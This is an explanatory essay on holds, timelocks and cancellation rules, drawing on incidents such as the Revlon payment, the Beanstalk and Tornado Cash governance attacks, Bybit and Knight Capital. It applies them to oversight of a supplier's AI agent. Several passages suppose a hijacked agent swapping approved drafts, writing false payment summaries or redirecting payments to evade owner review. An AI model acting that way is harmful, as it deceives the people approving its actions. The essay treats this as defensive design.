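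The appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022 for two reasons. The debt wasn't due until 2023, so the lenders weren't yet entitled to the money. The payment also had enough warning signs that a reasonable lender would have asked Citibank about it before keeping the money. Citibank had found its error within a day, but by the time of the ruling it had spent two years trying to recover the payment, and Revlon had filed for bankruptcy.

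An overnight hold would probably have prevented this, but holding every loan payment overnight would make many interest payments late. A selective hold would have been enough. The outgoing amount was more than a hundred times the interest due, and a program could have compared the two amounts without any information about the three fields. The same comparison would work on an agent's payments, as long as the expected amount comes from the contract or invoice records and not from the agent.

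## Smart contracts: timelocks at Compound and Beanstalk

Citibank could ask Revlon's lenders to return its money and then take them to court. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and no operator can reverse a payment on it, which is why crypto exchanges suspend withdrawals after a password change. The problem is harder for programs that run on blockchains, because one bad order can change the rules for everybody's money at once.

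A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold money, and it does whatever its code specifies. Compound is a set of smart contracts that take deposits and make loans. In October 2021 it held deposits worth $18.5 billion, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). Somebody must be able to repair and improve such a program, but anyone who can change the code can also take the money. Compound gives this power to the holders of a token called COMP, who get one vote per token. When a proposal wins, the contracts make the change themselves, with no final check by a person.

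Compound therefore uses a timelock, which is code that lets a transaction execute only after a fixed wait following its public announcement.

### How a timelock works

Suppose a developer wants to change the formula that sets Compound's interest rates. On the timetable in Compound's documentation, the change takes at least a week:

1. On Monday at noon, the developer publishes a proposal with the exact instructions that will run if it passes. Token holders have two days to read it.
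2. On Wednesday at noon, the voting contract records how many votes each holder has, and voting opens for three days.
3. On Saturday at noon, voting closes. If a majority is in favour, with at least 400,000 votes, anyone can put the proposal in the timelock's queue.
4. From the next Monday at noon, anyone can tell the contracts to execute it.

The proposer can cancel a proposal at any time before execution. Other people can cancel it only if the proposer no longer has the 25,000 COMP in votes needed to make a proposal.

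*Compound V2*, by the pseudonymous developer cursedid0l, explains the code behind the last two steps. When a proposal joins the queue, the timelock stores a hash of each instruction. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing even one digit of the text changes it. At execution, the timelock computes the hash again and runs the instruction only if the two hashes match. If someone queued a payment of 100 coins, nobody can execute a payment of 1,000 in its place. A proposal expires if nobody executes it within 14 days of the end of the wait.

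Someone has to trigger execution, but anyone can do it, so a proposal with even one willing supporter goes ahead unless someone cancels it. In practice this is close to a default-proceed rule, except that a vote has already approved the action.

The security company OpenZeppelin publishes a similar timelock that other projects can reuse. According to OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, it has separate roles for scheduling, cancelling and executing actions. A change that shortens the delay must itself wait out the existing delay. But scheduled actions never expire, so one that nobody executes or cancels could still run months later, when it no longer makes sense. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes a newer version, for the Sui blockchain, in which the chance to execute an action does expire.

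The wait also helps people who can't cancel anything. OpenZeppelin says it is meant to give users time to leave before a potentially dangerous change takes effect. A depositor who dislikes the new interest formula can withdraw on Sunday, even if everybody else voted for it. The holds on emails and bank payments don't offer similar protection, because the recipient of a misdirected email has no warning that it is coming.

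Some users can protect themselves only by leaving. When Compound expanded to a second blockchain, it built a timelock there that doesn't let anyone cancel a queued transaction. In an audit, OpenZeppelin (2023) objected that users might see a malicious transaction in the queue and be unable to stop it. Compound replied that the design was intentional because its governance can cancel a proposal earlier, while it waits on the first blockchain. That's reasonable if reviewers find every fault during the first wait, but if someone notices a fault during the second, nobody can cancel the transaction.

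### Beanstalk: a day in public view

Beanstalk issued a digital coin called the Bean, which was meant to be worth one dollar. Token holders voted on changes to Beanstalk's code. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, a proposal could take effect after a full voting period or through an emergency route that required only 24 hours and two thirds of the votes.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker bought enough votes to submit a proposal, which would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker. It then sat on the public ledger for a day. The rest of the attack took a single transaction at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April, which CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reconstructs:

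1. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion in other digital currencies through flash loans. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower has to repay it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.
2. The attacker deposited the money in Beanstalk, which granted votes in return. This gave the attacker more than 78% of all votes.
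3. The attacker voted for the proposal and triggered the emergency route. The 24 hours had passed and the votes exceeded two thirds, so the code executed the proposal.
4. The attacker used part of the stolen assets to repay the loans and kept the rest.

Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement from the development team, puts the theft at about $77 million, not counting Beanstalk's own coins. CertiK estimates a total loss of about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. Part of the gap comes from the 36 million Beans the attacker was left with, whose price had fallen to $0.22 each.

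As with the hijacked accounts discussed earlier, the delay needed an alert, a way to cancel and a reaction in time. The team could presumably have stopped the attack the day before, since it shut off governance and paused Beanstalk afterward. The failure seems to have been in the alert, because anyone could read the proposal but apparently nobody read and understood it before the attack.

Even a reader who understood the proposal might have underestimated it, because the attacker had nowhere near two thirds of the votes during those 24 hours. People could examine the proposal during the hold, but they couldn't see the votes that would pass it, because those votes didn't exist until the attacker used them.

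A longer wait would have given people more time to read the proposal, but the borrowed votes would have worked just as well after a month. Measuring voting power at an earlier moment is a more direct fix. Compound records it when voting opens, so a loan taken out and repaid in a single later transaction adds no votes. OpenZeppelin's code keeps a history of everyone's voting power for the same reason.

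Beanstalk instead moved governance from token holders to a five-of-nine multisig, a shared wallet in which at least five of the nine keyholders must approve an action. Beanstalk DAO's disclosures now warn users about the attack and this change.

No one could recall the funds. CertiK's tracing shows that by 15:24 that day the attacker had moved about 24,850 ether, worth $76 million, into Tornado Cash, a service that mixes people's coins to hide where they came from.

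### Reviewing one thing and running another

An attacker took over Tornado Cash's token-holder voting in May 2023. The attacker submitted a proposal, claiming it used the same logic as an earlier one that had passed. The code was nearly the same, but an extra function let the attacker delete the code later. After token holders approved the proposal, the attacker deleted its code and put a different program at the same address. When the proposal ran, it executed the new program, which gave the attacker more votes than everyone else combined.

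The wait didn't protect even the voters who read every line, because they had approved an address and the attacker could change the program stored there. A timelock's hash wouldn't necessarily catch this, since it covers the instruction to run the program at that address but not the program itself. Ethereum, the blockchain that Tornado Cash runs on, has since restricted the deletion of programs, which blocks this particular trick.

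An auditor can face the same problem even without an attacker. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, Beanstalk's auditor said after the theft that the code Beanstalk was running differed from the code it had audited. The developers disputed the auditor's account.

The design recommended earlier for an agent's email, in which a separate program sends a draft after thirty seconds, is open to the same swap. If the program holds only the order "send draft 17" and the agent can still edit that draft, the client may receive a different text from the one the owner approved. The program should keep its own copy of the message, including the recipient and any attachments, and send that copy. Even then, if the email links to a shared document, the agent could change the document after the owner has read it. The agent could also redirect an approved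 payment to "the supplier's saved bank details" if it can edit those details.

### Compound: the repair had to wait too

Compound's failure came from an honest mistake. The protocol rewards its users with COMP tokens, and Proposal 62 was meant to let it set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. The proposal's developer published it on 21 September 2021. According to Compound Digest, token holders cast 729,781 votes for it and none against.

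The proposal took effect on 29 September. According to a comment in CryptoSlate's *How the tiniest of errors resulted in an $80 million loss*, its code used ">" in two places where it needed ">=". As a result, some users could claim far more COMP than the protocol owed them.

The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported within hours that users had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million. Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, estimated the worst case at 280,000 COMP, the faulty contract's entire balance.

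He couldn't switch the rewards off because the company had handed control to the token holders. Any repair would take at least seven days, since it had to go through the same process that had introduced the bug. The 280,000 limit also proved too low, because a reservoir contract tops up the one that pays rewards. While the repair waited, someone triggered a $68.8 million top-up, according to Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug*.

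| Date (2021) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 September | Developer publishes Proposal 62 |
| 29 September | Proposal 62 takes effect and the overpayments begin |
| Within hours | Another developer submits Proposal 63, which would stop all rewards for the time being |
| 6 October | That developer cancels Proposal 63 after it has won its vote |
| 8 October | Proposal 64 takes effect and fixes the bug |

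Compound Digest counted 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP that users returned and about 200,000 more that were still missing in mid-October, or about 363,000 in all. Users claimed 168,000 of these in the first few hours and the other 195,000 or so while everyone knew about the bug and was waiting for a repair. Tally, which runs a website for token-holder votes, valued 190,000 COMP at around $60 million in its newsletter, so the claims made during the wait were also worth about $60 million, though users later returned some of the tokens.

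These claims are part of C(w), the cost of waiting. For a repair, that cost is the money lost before the repair takes effect, and it can exceed what the hold was likely to save.

But the delay also gave Compound time to replace a crude repair, Proposal 63, with a better one. Proposal 63 would have made all claims fail. Several outside services claimed rewards automatically whenever their users made a transaction, so those transactions would have failed too. Some token holders thought this would be worse than losing the remaining COMP. The proposal won by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but its author withdrew it, and Proposal 64 fixed the bug without breaking those services. With no delay, Compound would probably have stopped most of the loss on the first day but disrupted the outside services.

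More time to reread the same code probably wouldn't have caught the bug, since several people vetted Proposal 62 and nobody noticed the missing characters. Compound had added the two-day reading period at the community's request so that developers could check proposals for errors, according to an earlier proposal on Tally. After the bug was discovered, the community discussed more testing and simulation, which would give reviewers new information during the wait.

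Tally suggested another option, a fast track with a much shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. Beanstalk's emergency route had this design, and it failed six months later. Basing votes on token holdings at an earlier moment would have made it safer, but an attacker who actually owned two thirds of the tokens could still have used it.

Recovering the money depended on the recipients' goodwill. Leshner asked them to return the tokens and keep 10% as a reward, and wrote that Compound would otherwise report the tokens to the US tax authorities as income. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* reports that this threat caused an uproar, and he soon took a friendlier tone. Recipients returned about 45% of what they had wrongly claimed. UK receiving banks return a far smaller share in scam cases, but many of these recipients had been lucky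 and weren't trying to hide.

### Pause roles

A timelock delays a repair just as it delays an attack, because both are new code. Many protocols therefore make changes wait but let a small group pause things immediately, since a person who can only switch a function off can't use that power to send the money to themselves.

Compound already had such a group in 2021. Its Pause Guardian can switch off new deposits, new loans, transfers of deposits, and liquidations, in which the protocol sells a borrower's collateral to protect lenders. It can't switch these functions back on, and it can't stop people from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans. Reward claims weren't on the list, so the guardian couldn't help with the bug in Proposal 62. To include them, the list's designers would have had to foresee that rewards might go wrong.

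A pause can also do harm. If the guardian stops liquidations by mistake and prices fall, lenders can lose money. The guardian can't undo its own pause, so token holders have to, which takes another week under Compound's ordinary process. Letting the guardian unpause would be faster, but a careless or dishonest guardian could then turn a dangerous function back on before token holders had worked out what was wrong.

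A pause role that can cancel proposals is more powerful, and Compound added one after a proposal that threatened $24 million of the protocol's assets passed with 51% of the vote in 2024. OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* reports that the company spotted irregularities and warned the community. The proposer then agreed to cancel the proposal, and in exchange Compound introduced fee sharing for token holders. The timelock gave people time to negotiate, but under Compound's rules nobody else could cancel the proposal as long as the proposer kept enough votes, so the proposer had a strong bargaining position.

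Token holders then created a Proposal Guardian, which could cancel malicious proposals, and gave the role to the community multisig. They limited its term so that it would lapse unless they renewed it. According to Tally's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025), the role expired on 17 February 2025, and nobody proposed renewing it until 26 March. The vote and the timelock took at least another week, so Compound had no Proposal Guardian for more than six weeks. The role expired again on 11 September, and Tally's entry for the next renewal is dated three days later. In February 2026 the Compound Foundation (2026) proposed extending the term to February 2030, which would prevent such gaps but give token holders fewer occasions to reconsider the role.

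The main objection to these roles is that they put a few people back in charge. Compound's first voting system had a guardian that could cancel any proposal before it ran, and OpenZeppelin's audit (2020) described the account as highly privileged. A group with that power can block changes that the majority wants, including a proposal to remove the group itself. OpenZeppelin's documentation warns of this with any group whose members can each schedule and cancel actions.

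Maple Finance, another lending protocol, partly guards against abuse of the power to cancel. According to its *GovernorTimelock* documentation, the holder of the cancelling role can cancel proposals but not changes to who holds which role. An abusive canceller can therefore cause delay but can't block their own removal.

The supplier could divide the powers over its agent in the same way. Any employee could have a button that stops the agent's outgoing messages, but only the owner could let them resume. An employee who presses the button by mistake delays some quotations, which is usually less harmful than letting the agent keep sending while someone looks for the owner.

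### Vaults and shared wallets

Compound's timelock protects a program that many people use. Someone who keeps their own coins has a simpler problem. A thief who copies their private key, the secret number that authorises payments, can take everything in one transaction. Researchers and developers have proposed Bitcoin "vaults" that delay each withdrawal. One of the best known is OP_VAULT, which James O'Beirne proposed in 2023.

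Suppose the furniture supplier keeps savings in a vault that delays withdrawals by 24 hours. The supplier starts withdrawals with an everyday key and keeps a recovery key somewhere safer. A thief copies the everyday key and starts a withdrawal at 02:00. Anyone can see the attempt on the blockchain, but the thief can't take the coins until 02:00 the next day. Before then, the supplier uses the recovery key to send them to a backup address it chose when it set up the vault.

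The recovery key can only send the coins to the backup address. A thief who steals only that key could be a nuisance, but the coins would still belong to the supplier. The vault separates the power to stop an action from the power to start one, much as Compound's Pause Guardian does. An agent could hold the everyday key, provided that it never has access to the recovery key.

The supplier, or a program working for it, has to watch the blockchain every day, including long weekends, when a thief would prefer to strike. It also has to get the recovery transaction onto the ledger in time, which could be expensive when the network is busy. Vaults of this kind need new Bitcoin instructions, which many independent participants would have to adopt. Owners can build a cruder version by signing the permitted transactions in advance and destroying the signing key, but they have to fix the amounts and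 destinations before they know what they will need.

Ethereum users can add a delay without changing the blockchain. Safe, a widely used multisig wallet, accepts add-on programs called modules, and the developer group Gnosis Guild offers one that puts transactions in a queue. Someone with limited authority can propose a payment, which then waits for a set time. The wallet's owners can have the queue skip it, and it can also expire if nobody executes it. The delay covers only payments made through the module, so a transaction that enough owners sign directly executes at once.

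### Bybit: signatures without a wait

The exchange Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a Safe wallet that required several signatures. On 21 February 2025, its staff approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets. Attackers, whom the FBI later linked to North Korea, had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page on which the signers checked their transactions. The page showed the transfer they expected, but the transaction they signed replaced the code that controlled the wallet. The attackers then took about $1.5 billion.

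Several people had to approve the transaction, but they all relied on the same false page, so the extra signatures added as little protection as Citibank's second and third approvals.

The wallet's code changed immediately after the last signature. A delay of a few hours might have prevented the theft, but only if Bybit had checked the queued transaction itself, where an order to replace a wallet's code looks nothing like a transfer. Checking the balance would have shown nothing wrong, because all the money would still have been in the wallet during the wait. Bybit would have needed a second program, independent of Safe's web page, to read the queued transaction and raise an alarm.

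The signers could also have made that check before signing, without any delay. But a hold gives people who had no part in the approval a chance to look. It would have caused Bybit little inconvenience, since an exchange can usually plan transfers out of long-term storage hours ahead. Bybit could have held changes to the wallet's code even longer, because these are rare and customers don't wait for them.

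For an agent's payments, the page the owner checks matters as much as the length of the hold. If the agent writes the summary ("£800 to the timber merchant"), a hijacked agent can write a false one, and the owner will approve it whether the hold lasts thirty seconds or a day. The payment software should therefore take the amount and account number from the held order and show them on a screen the agent can't change.

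## Securities markets: cancelled trades and faster settlement

Unlike a blockchain, a stock exchange has an operator, whose officials can cancel a trade even if one side objects. They do so only in narrow cases, even though a US share trade isn't complete until the next business day.

### Execution, clearing and settlement

Suppose a broker buys 1,000 shares for a client at $40 each on a Monday. The trade goes through three stages:

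1. At 10:00 the exchange matches the broker's order with someone else's order to sell. This is execution. The buyer now owes $40,000 and the seller owes 1,000 shares.
2. A clearing house steps between the two sides, so that each deals with it and not with the other. It offsets each broker's purchases against its sales and collects a deposit, called margin, in case a broker can't pay. This is clearing.
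3. On Tuesday the shares and the money change hands. This is settlement.

Neither the buyer nor the seller can cancel a trade during the day between execution and settlement, so that day does not serve as a hold for them. Mondaq (2023) describes the US settlement rule as covering contracts that provide for payment and delivery by the next business day. The contract exists from the moment of the trade, and only delivery comes later. A trade made at 10:00 on Monday is therefore final for the buyer and seller at that time.

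One reason is that other people quickly depend on the trade. At 10:05 the buyer might resell the shares for $41. If the first seller could cancel at 10:30, the buyer would still owe 1,000 shares but would no longer be due to receive them. Other traders also saw the $40 price and may have acted on it.

Traders who had made no mistake could also profit from a right to cancel. Suppose a buyer can cancel within half an hour, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by $1 in that time. The buyer would keep the shares after a rise and return them after a fall, making an average of $0.50 per share at the seller's expense. Sellers would charge more or stop trading. Gmail can let anyone take back an email within thirty seconds because hardly anyone can profit from doing so.

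### When an exchange will cancel a trade

US exchanges make an exception for "clearly erroneous" trades. Under the rule Nasdaq (2022) adopted, a member firm whose order went in by mistake can ask for a review, while an ordinary investor has to go through a broker. The firm must complain in writing within 30 minutes of execution and give the facts that make it think the trade was an error. Nasdaq then notifies the other party to the trade.

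A Nasdaq official decides whether the trade was a clear error, usually within 30 minutes of the complaint and at the latest by the start of the next day's trading. If the official finds a clear error, Nasdaq voids the trade and removes it from the public price record. For trades at extreme prices outside normal trading hours, Nasdaq may accept a complaint up to 60 minutes after the trade. Senior Nasdaq officials can also act without a complaint.

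Some trades in listed shares take place away from any exchange. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* sets the same thresholds for these trades, and FINRA generally follows the decision of an exchange that has cancelled similar ones. A FINRA officer normally acts within 30 minutes of learning about the trade.

The main test is how far the price was from a reference price, usually that of the last trade before the mistake.

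| Reference price or event | Minimum gap outside 9:30–16:00 | Minimum gap in the daytime, for securities without price bands |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Over $50 | 6% | 3% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Most shares have daytime price bands, which stop trades too far from the recent price. Since late 2022, exchanges have let almost all daytime trades inside the bands stand. They still review a few kinds, such as trades made after the exchange had halted the stock, or trades in a newly listed share whose reference price was wrong.

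Suppose a stock last traded at $40, and at 17:00 a broker means to offer 1,000 shares at that price but types $34 by mistake. The highest bid in the thin evening market is $34, so the shares sell at 15% below the reference price, past the 10% threshold. If the broker complains by 17:30, Nasdaq should cancel the trade and the client should keep the shares.

If the best bid had been $37, the order would have executed at $37, only 7.5% below the reference price. The same typing error would then have cost the client $3,000, and Nasdaq would have let the trade stand.

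Any fixed threshold produces results like this. The steps in the table also mean that a trade in a $50 stock must be off by $5 to qualify, while a trade in a $51 stock must be off by only $3.06. But a firm can work out in seconds whether it has a case, and the official doesn't have to guess what the trader intended. Older Nasdaq guidance warned that simply asserting a mistake might not be enough. Nasdaq also charges $250 for each failed complaint after the first two in a month, which discourages firms from filing speculative complaints about small trades.

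A price test can't detect other kinds of mistake. If the broker sells 10,000 shares instead of 1,000, or the right number of shares in the wrong company, the price may be normal. Nasdaq's definition of an error mentions both cases, but the numerical test is still based on price. If an agent picked the wrong company from a list, much as the supplier's agent picked the wrong client, the trade would therefore stand. The agent's owner could only make the opposite trade at the current price and bear the difference.

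The two sides can also agree to cancel or change a trade. Cboe, which runs several US options exchanges, planned to give its customers an online tool for this from 28 September 2026 (Nikolova, 2026, *Cboe to launch self-service Mutual Adjust/Bust tool in Customer Web Portal*). MIAX, a smaller exchange group, has a complaint form that lets a firm ask for a different price instead of a cancellation (*Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal*, 2023). If the buyer at $34 has already sold the shares, a new price of $39 would recover most of the seller's loss and still leave the buyer with shares to deliver.

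### The cancellations of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their 14:40 level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel these trades, but they let many others at very bad prices stand.

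For a stock priced at $40 at 14:40, the cutoff for cancelling trades was $16. Someone who sold at $15.90 got the shares back, but someone who sold at $16.10 lost almost $24 a share.

Cancellation could also hurt buyers. Suppose a trader bought shares at $15 during the crash and sold them at $30 a few minutes later. The purchase was more than 60% away from the reference price and the sale only 25% away, so the exchanges would have cancelled the purchase but not the sale. The trader would then have owed shares it didn't have. If it had to buy them at $40, it would have lost $10 a share instead of making $15.

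FOW reports that during the crash, firms whose automated systems had shut down considered the risk of cancelled trades when they decided what to do next. The regulators' report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), drew on interviews with market participants. Many of them complained that the process behind the 60% line was not transparent, according to a passage reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). The report also concluded that uncertainty about cancellations can make people less willing to offer to trade.

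A trader who buys in a falling market helps to stop the fall, but has less reason to buy if an exchange might later cancel the purchase. The possibility of cancellation could therefore have made prices fall further during the crash, a drawback that email recall doesn't have.

In September 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved more objective rules on a trial basis. The rules set the 30% threshold for events that involve 20 or more securities and gave officials less discretion. The exchanges made the rules permanent in 2022.

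### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software began trading shares that no customer had ordered. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest the function.

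In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function started and, without its counter, kept sending orders.

In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

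The exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. In most of the others, each trade was fairly close to the market price at that moment. Knight's mistake was the number of trades, which a price test doesn't measure.

Knight had almost an hour and a half of warning before trading began at 9:30. From 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error labelled with the old function's name. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

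Once the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the exchanges. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. This switched on the old function there too, and the losses grew faster.

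Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). In its order, the SEC criticised Knight for giving staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The router wasn't an AI agent, but an agent caught in a loop could do the same kind of damage, and Knight's case shows why a hold might not stop it. Suppose Knight had held every order for thirty seconds. If staff still took 45 minutes to stop the router, they could have cancelled only the orders from the last thirty seconds, about 1% of the total. If nobody cancels anything until time T, a hold of length w stops a share w/T of the actions. That estimate is optimistic for Knight, whose staff noticed the problem from completed trades. A hold would have delayed those trades by thirty seconds and probably delayed the discovery by as much.

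An automatic limit would have worked much better. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

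The SEC also noted that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The furniture supplier could use a similar check on its agent. If 12 clients have asked for quotations and the agent tries to send a thirteenth quotation, the mail software can stop all the agent's messages until a person has looked, so nobody has to attempt a repair while messages are still going out.

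### One day to settle

The SEC adopted one-day settlement in February 2023, and US brokers switched from two days to one in May 2024. According to the law firm Cooley (2023), the stated aim was to reduce credit, market and liquidity risks.

Most of these risks come from the chance that a broker fails before it pays. If a broker that bought shares at $40 fails, the clearing house still has to pay the seller, and it may get only $38 when it sells the shares. The longer the wait, the further the price can move. If a stock typically moves 2% a day and each day's move is independent of the last, it typically moves 2% × √2 = 2.8% over two days. Cutting the wait from two days to one reduces this risk by 29% for each trade and roughly halves the number of unsettled trades at any moment.

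Brokers can therefore leave smaller deposits with the clearing house. Its guarantee fund shrank by about $3 billion, or 23%, after the change. Deposits also rise and fall with trading volume and price swings, so the shorter cycle may not explain the whole drop.

Faster settlement left firms less time to correct paperwork. It didn't shorten any right to cancel a trade, because there was none. Suppose a fund manager buys 10,000 shares on Monday and wants 6,000 for one fund and 4,000 for another, but the broker books them the wrong way round. The purchase is fine, so the two firms can correct the booking without involving the seller. With two-day settlement, they could compare records on Tuesday and settle on time on Wednesday. Now that settlement takes one day, they need to find the error on Monday evening.

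Ascensus' *SEC Finalizes Changes to Clearance and Settlement of Securities* notes that the SEC's rules require brokers to have agreements or procedures for completing these checks as soon as technologically practicable. Finishing them quickly is harder for a manager in London, where it is already 21:00 when the New York market closes. Brokers also have less time to collect payment from customers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the SEC considered such effects but decided not to change the related rules, partly because firms had until 2024 to prepare.

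The feared rise in failed deliveries didn't happen. In the clearing house's main system, sellers failed to make about 2% of deliveries on time both before and after the change. This is reassuring, but the failure rate is a poor measure of mistakes. It leaves out the wages a firm pays to keep staff late to find a booking error, and shares booked to the wrong fund can still arrive on time. There seems to be no comparable public data on errors that firms correct before settlement, so nobody outside the industry can say how many more now get through.

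In one unusual case, the shorter cycle does reduce the power to cancel. FINRA can void several days of trades if they were all based on the same serious misunderstanding about a share issue, such as how many new shares a company has created. But it can't cancel trades that have reached their settlement date. If someone discovers such an error on Tuesday afternoon, it is now too late to cancel Monday's trades, which FINRA could still have cancelled under two-day settlement.

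The EU and the UK plan to move to one-day settlement on 11 October 2027. The change may go less smoothly there than it did in the US, because European trades pass through many more settlement systems and several currencies. In Europe, correcting a mistake that two New York firms could fix with a phone call may involve a clearing house, two depositories and a currency trade.

### Price bands, halts and speed bumps

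Exchanges now rely mainly on preventing bad trades. During the day, US price bands allow trades only within a set percentage of a stock's average price over the last five minutes. The limit is 5% for most large companies, so a stock that averaged $40 can trade between $38 and $42.

Suppose a mistaken order to sell a huge number of shares pushes the stock down to $38, the lower limit of its price band. The rest of the order has to wait. If other traders see a bargain and buy, the price rises from the limit and trading continues. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading, normally for five minutes. The wait lets other traders show whether the price was a mistake. After real bad news, few people will want to buy at $38, and the stock can reopen at a lower price.

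In a notice published by the SEC (2022), Nasdaq argued that this protection could be better than cancelling trades afterwards, because the bad trade never happens. It also avoids the problem of a trader having already resold the shares. However, smaller errors become final. A mistaken sale at $38.10 costs the client almost 5%, and since 2022 the exchange has rarely reviewed such sales.

The bands didn't exist yet in August 2012, and they wouldn't have stopped Knight in time if they had. The SEC's order links Knight to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks, so in many of the others the router could probably have continued buying and selling inside the bands.

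Halts can also cause harm. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single one. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket. That was much harder when they couldn't trade some of the shares or the fund itself. Some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth, and the investors who sold then bore the loss. The exchanges nevertheless say, in a submission on the LULD Plan (the "limit up-limit down" agreement that created the bands), that the system has reduced the harm from sudden price moves and erroneous trades, though they run the system and so aren't independent judges of it.

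Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are due to start trading through the night on 6 December 2026. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) explains that the night sessions generally accept only limit orders, which name the worst price the trader will take. This would keep out orders entered without a price, which could otherwise execute at almost any price in a thin market.

The night bands are much wider. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the lower band is generally 20% below the closing price or the price at 19:45, whichever is lower, and the upper band is 20% above whichever is higher. A stock that closes at $40 and trades at $42 at 19:45 can therefore sell for anything from $32 to $50.40 overnight.

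Trading won't pause automatically when a stock reaches a night band. The stock's main exchange may halt trading, for instance if the bands are preventing the price from adjusting to news, but the halt lasts for the rest of the session. An investor who wants to sell at 22:00 might have to wait until after 04:00. The SEC accepted this partly because more people will be trading by then, which should produce a better price.

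Nasdaq's rules on clearly erroneous trades will also apply at night, according to the SEC order that approved the longer hours. If Nasdaq uses its existing evening thresholds, a mistaken sale of the $40 stock at $34 would be inside the bands but could still be cancelled. The broker would have the usual 30 minutes to file a complaint. If an automated trading program made the mistake at 02:00, somebody would have to be awake to notice it, or a second program would have to be able to file the complaint.

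The shortest deliberate delay in US share trading is 350 microseconds, or 0.00035 seconds. The exchange IEX creates it by sending incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre. IEX uses the delay to update its own prices, and it is too short for a person to catch a mistake.

Suppose an investor has an order at IEX to buy 1,000 shares at the midpoint of the market's best prices, now $40.00. Prices on other exchanges then fall, lowering the midpoint to $39.98. A fast trader sees the change before it reaches IEX and sends an order to sell at $40.00. While that order travels through the coil, IEX receives the new prices and lowers the investor's price to $39.98. The fast trader can no longer sell to the investor at the outdated price, which would have cost the investor an extra $20.

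When the SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, it considered delays of less than a millisecond too short to matter for its rules on access to prices. They can still matter to a trader who sends parts of a large order to several exchanges at once, because prices elsewhere may change while IEX delays one part. For an investor who plans to hold the shares for years, the wait itself makes almost no difference.

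## Contract law: when an agent's message binds and when it can be withdrawn

Traders on a stock exchange agree in advance to its rules on cancelled trades, but the furniture supplier and its clients usually have no such agreement. If the supplier's agent emails a client the wrong price, ordinary contract law determines whether the supplier has to honour it.

Suppose a supplier tells its agent to offer 400 chairs to a client abroad at $90 each, and the agent writes $60. The email is an offer because it names the goods, the quantity and the delivery date and asks for a yes or no. If the client says yes, there is a contract, and the supplier receives $24,000 instead of $36,000. Whether the supplier can still get out depends on how far the email and the client's reply have got.

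### Withdrawing an offer and revoking it

The UN sales convention (CISG) governs many sales of goods between businesses in different countries. According to CISG-online's *Art. 15 CISG*, an offer takes effect when it reaches the other party, and the sender can withdraw it if the withdrawal arrives before or with the offer. UNIDROIT's *Chapter 2*, part of its model principles for commercial contracts in general, copies the rule word for word.

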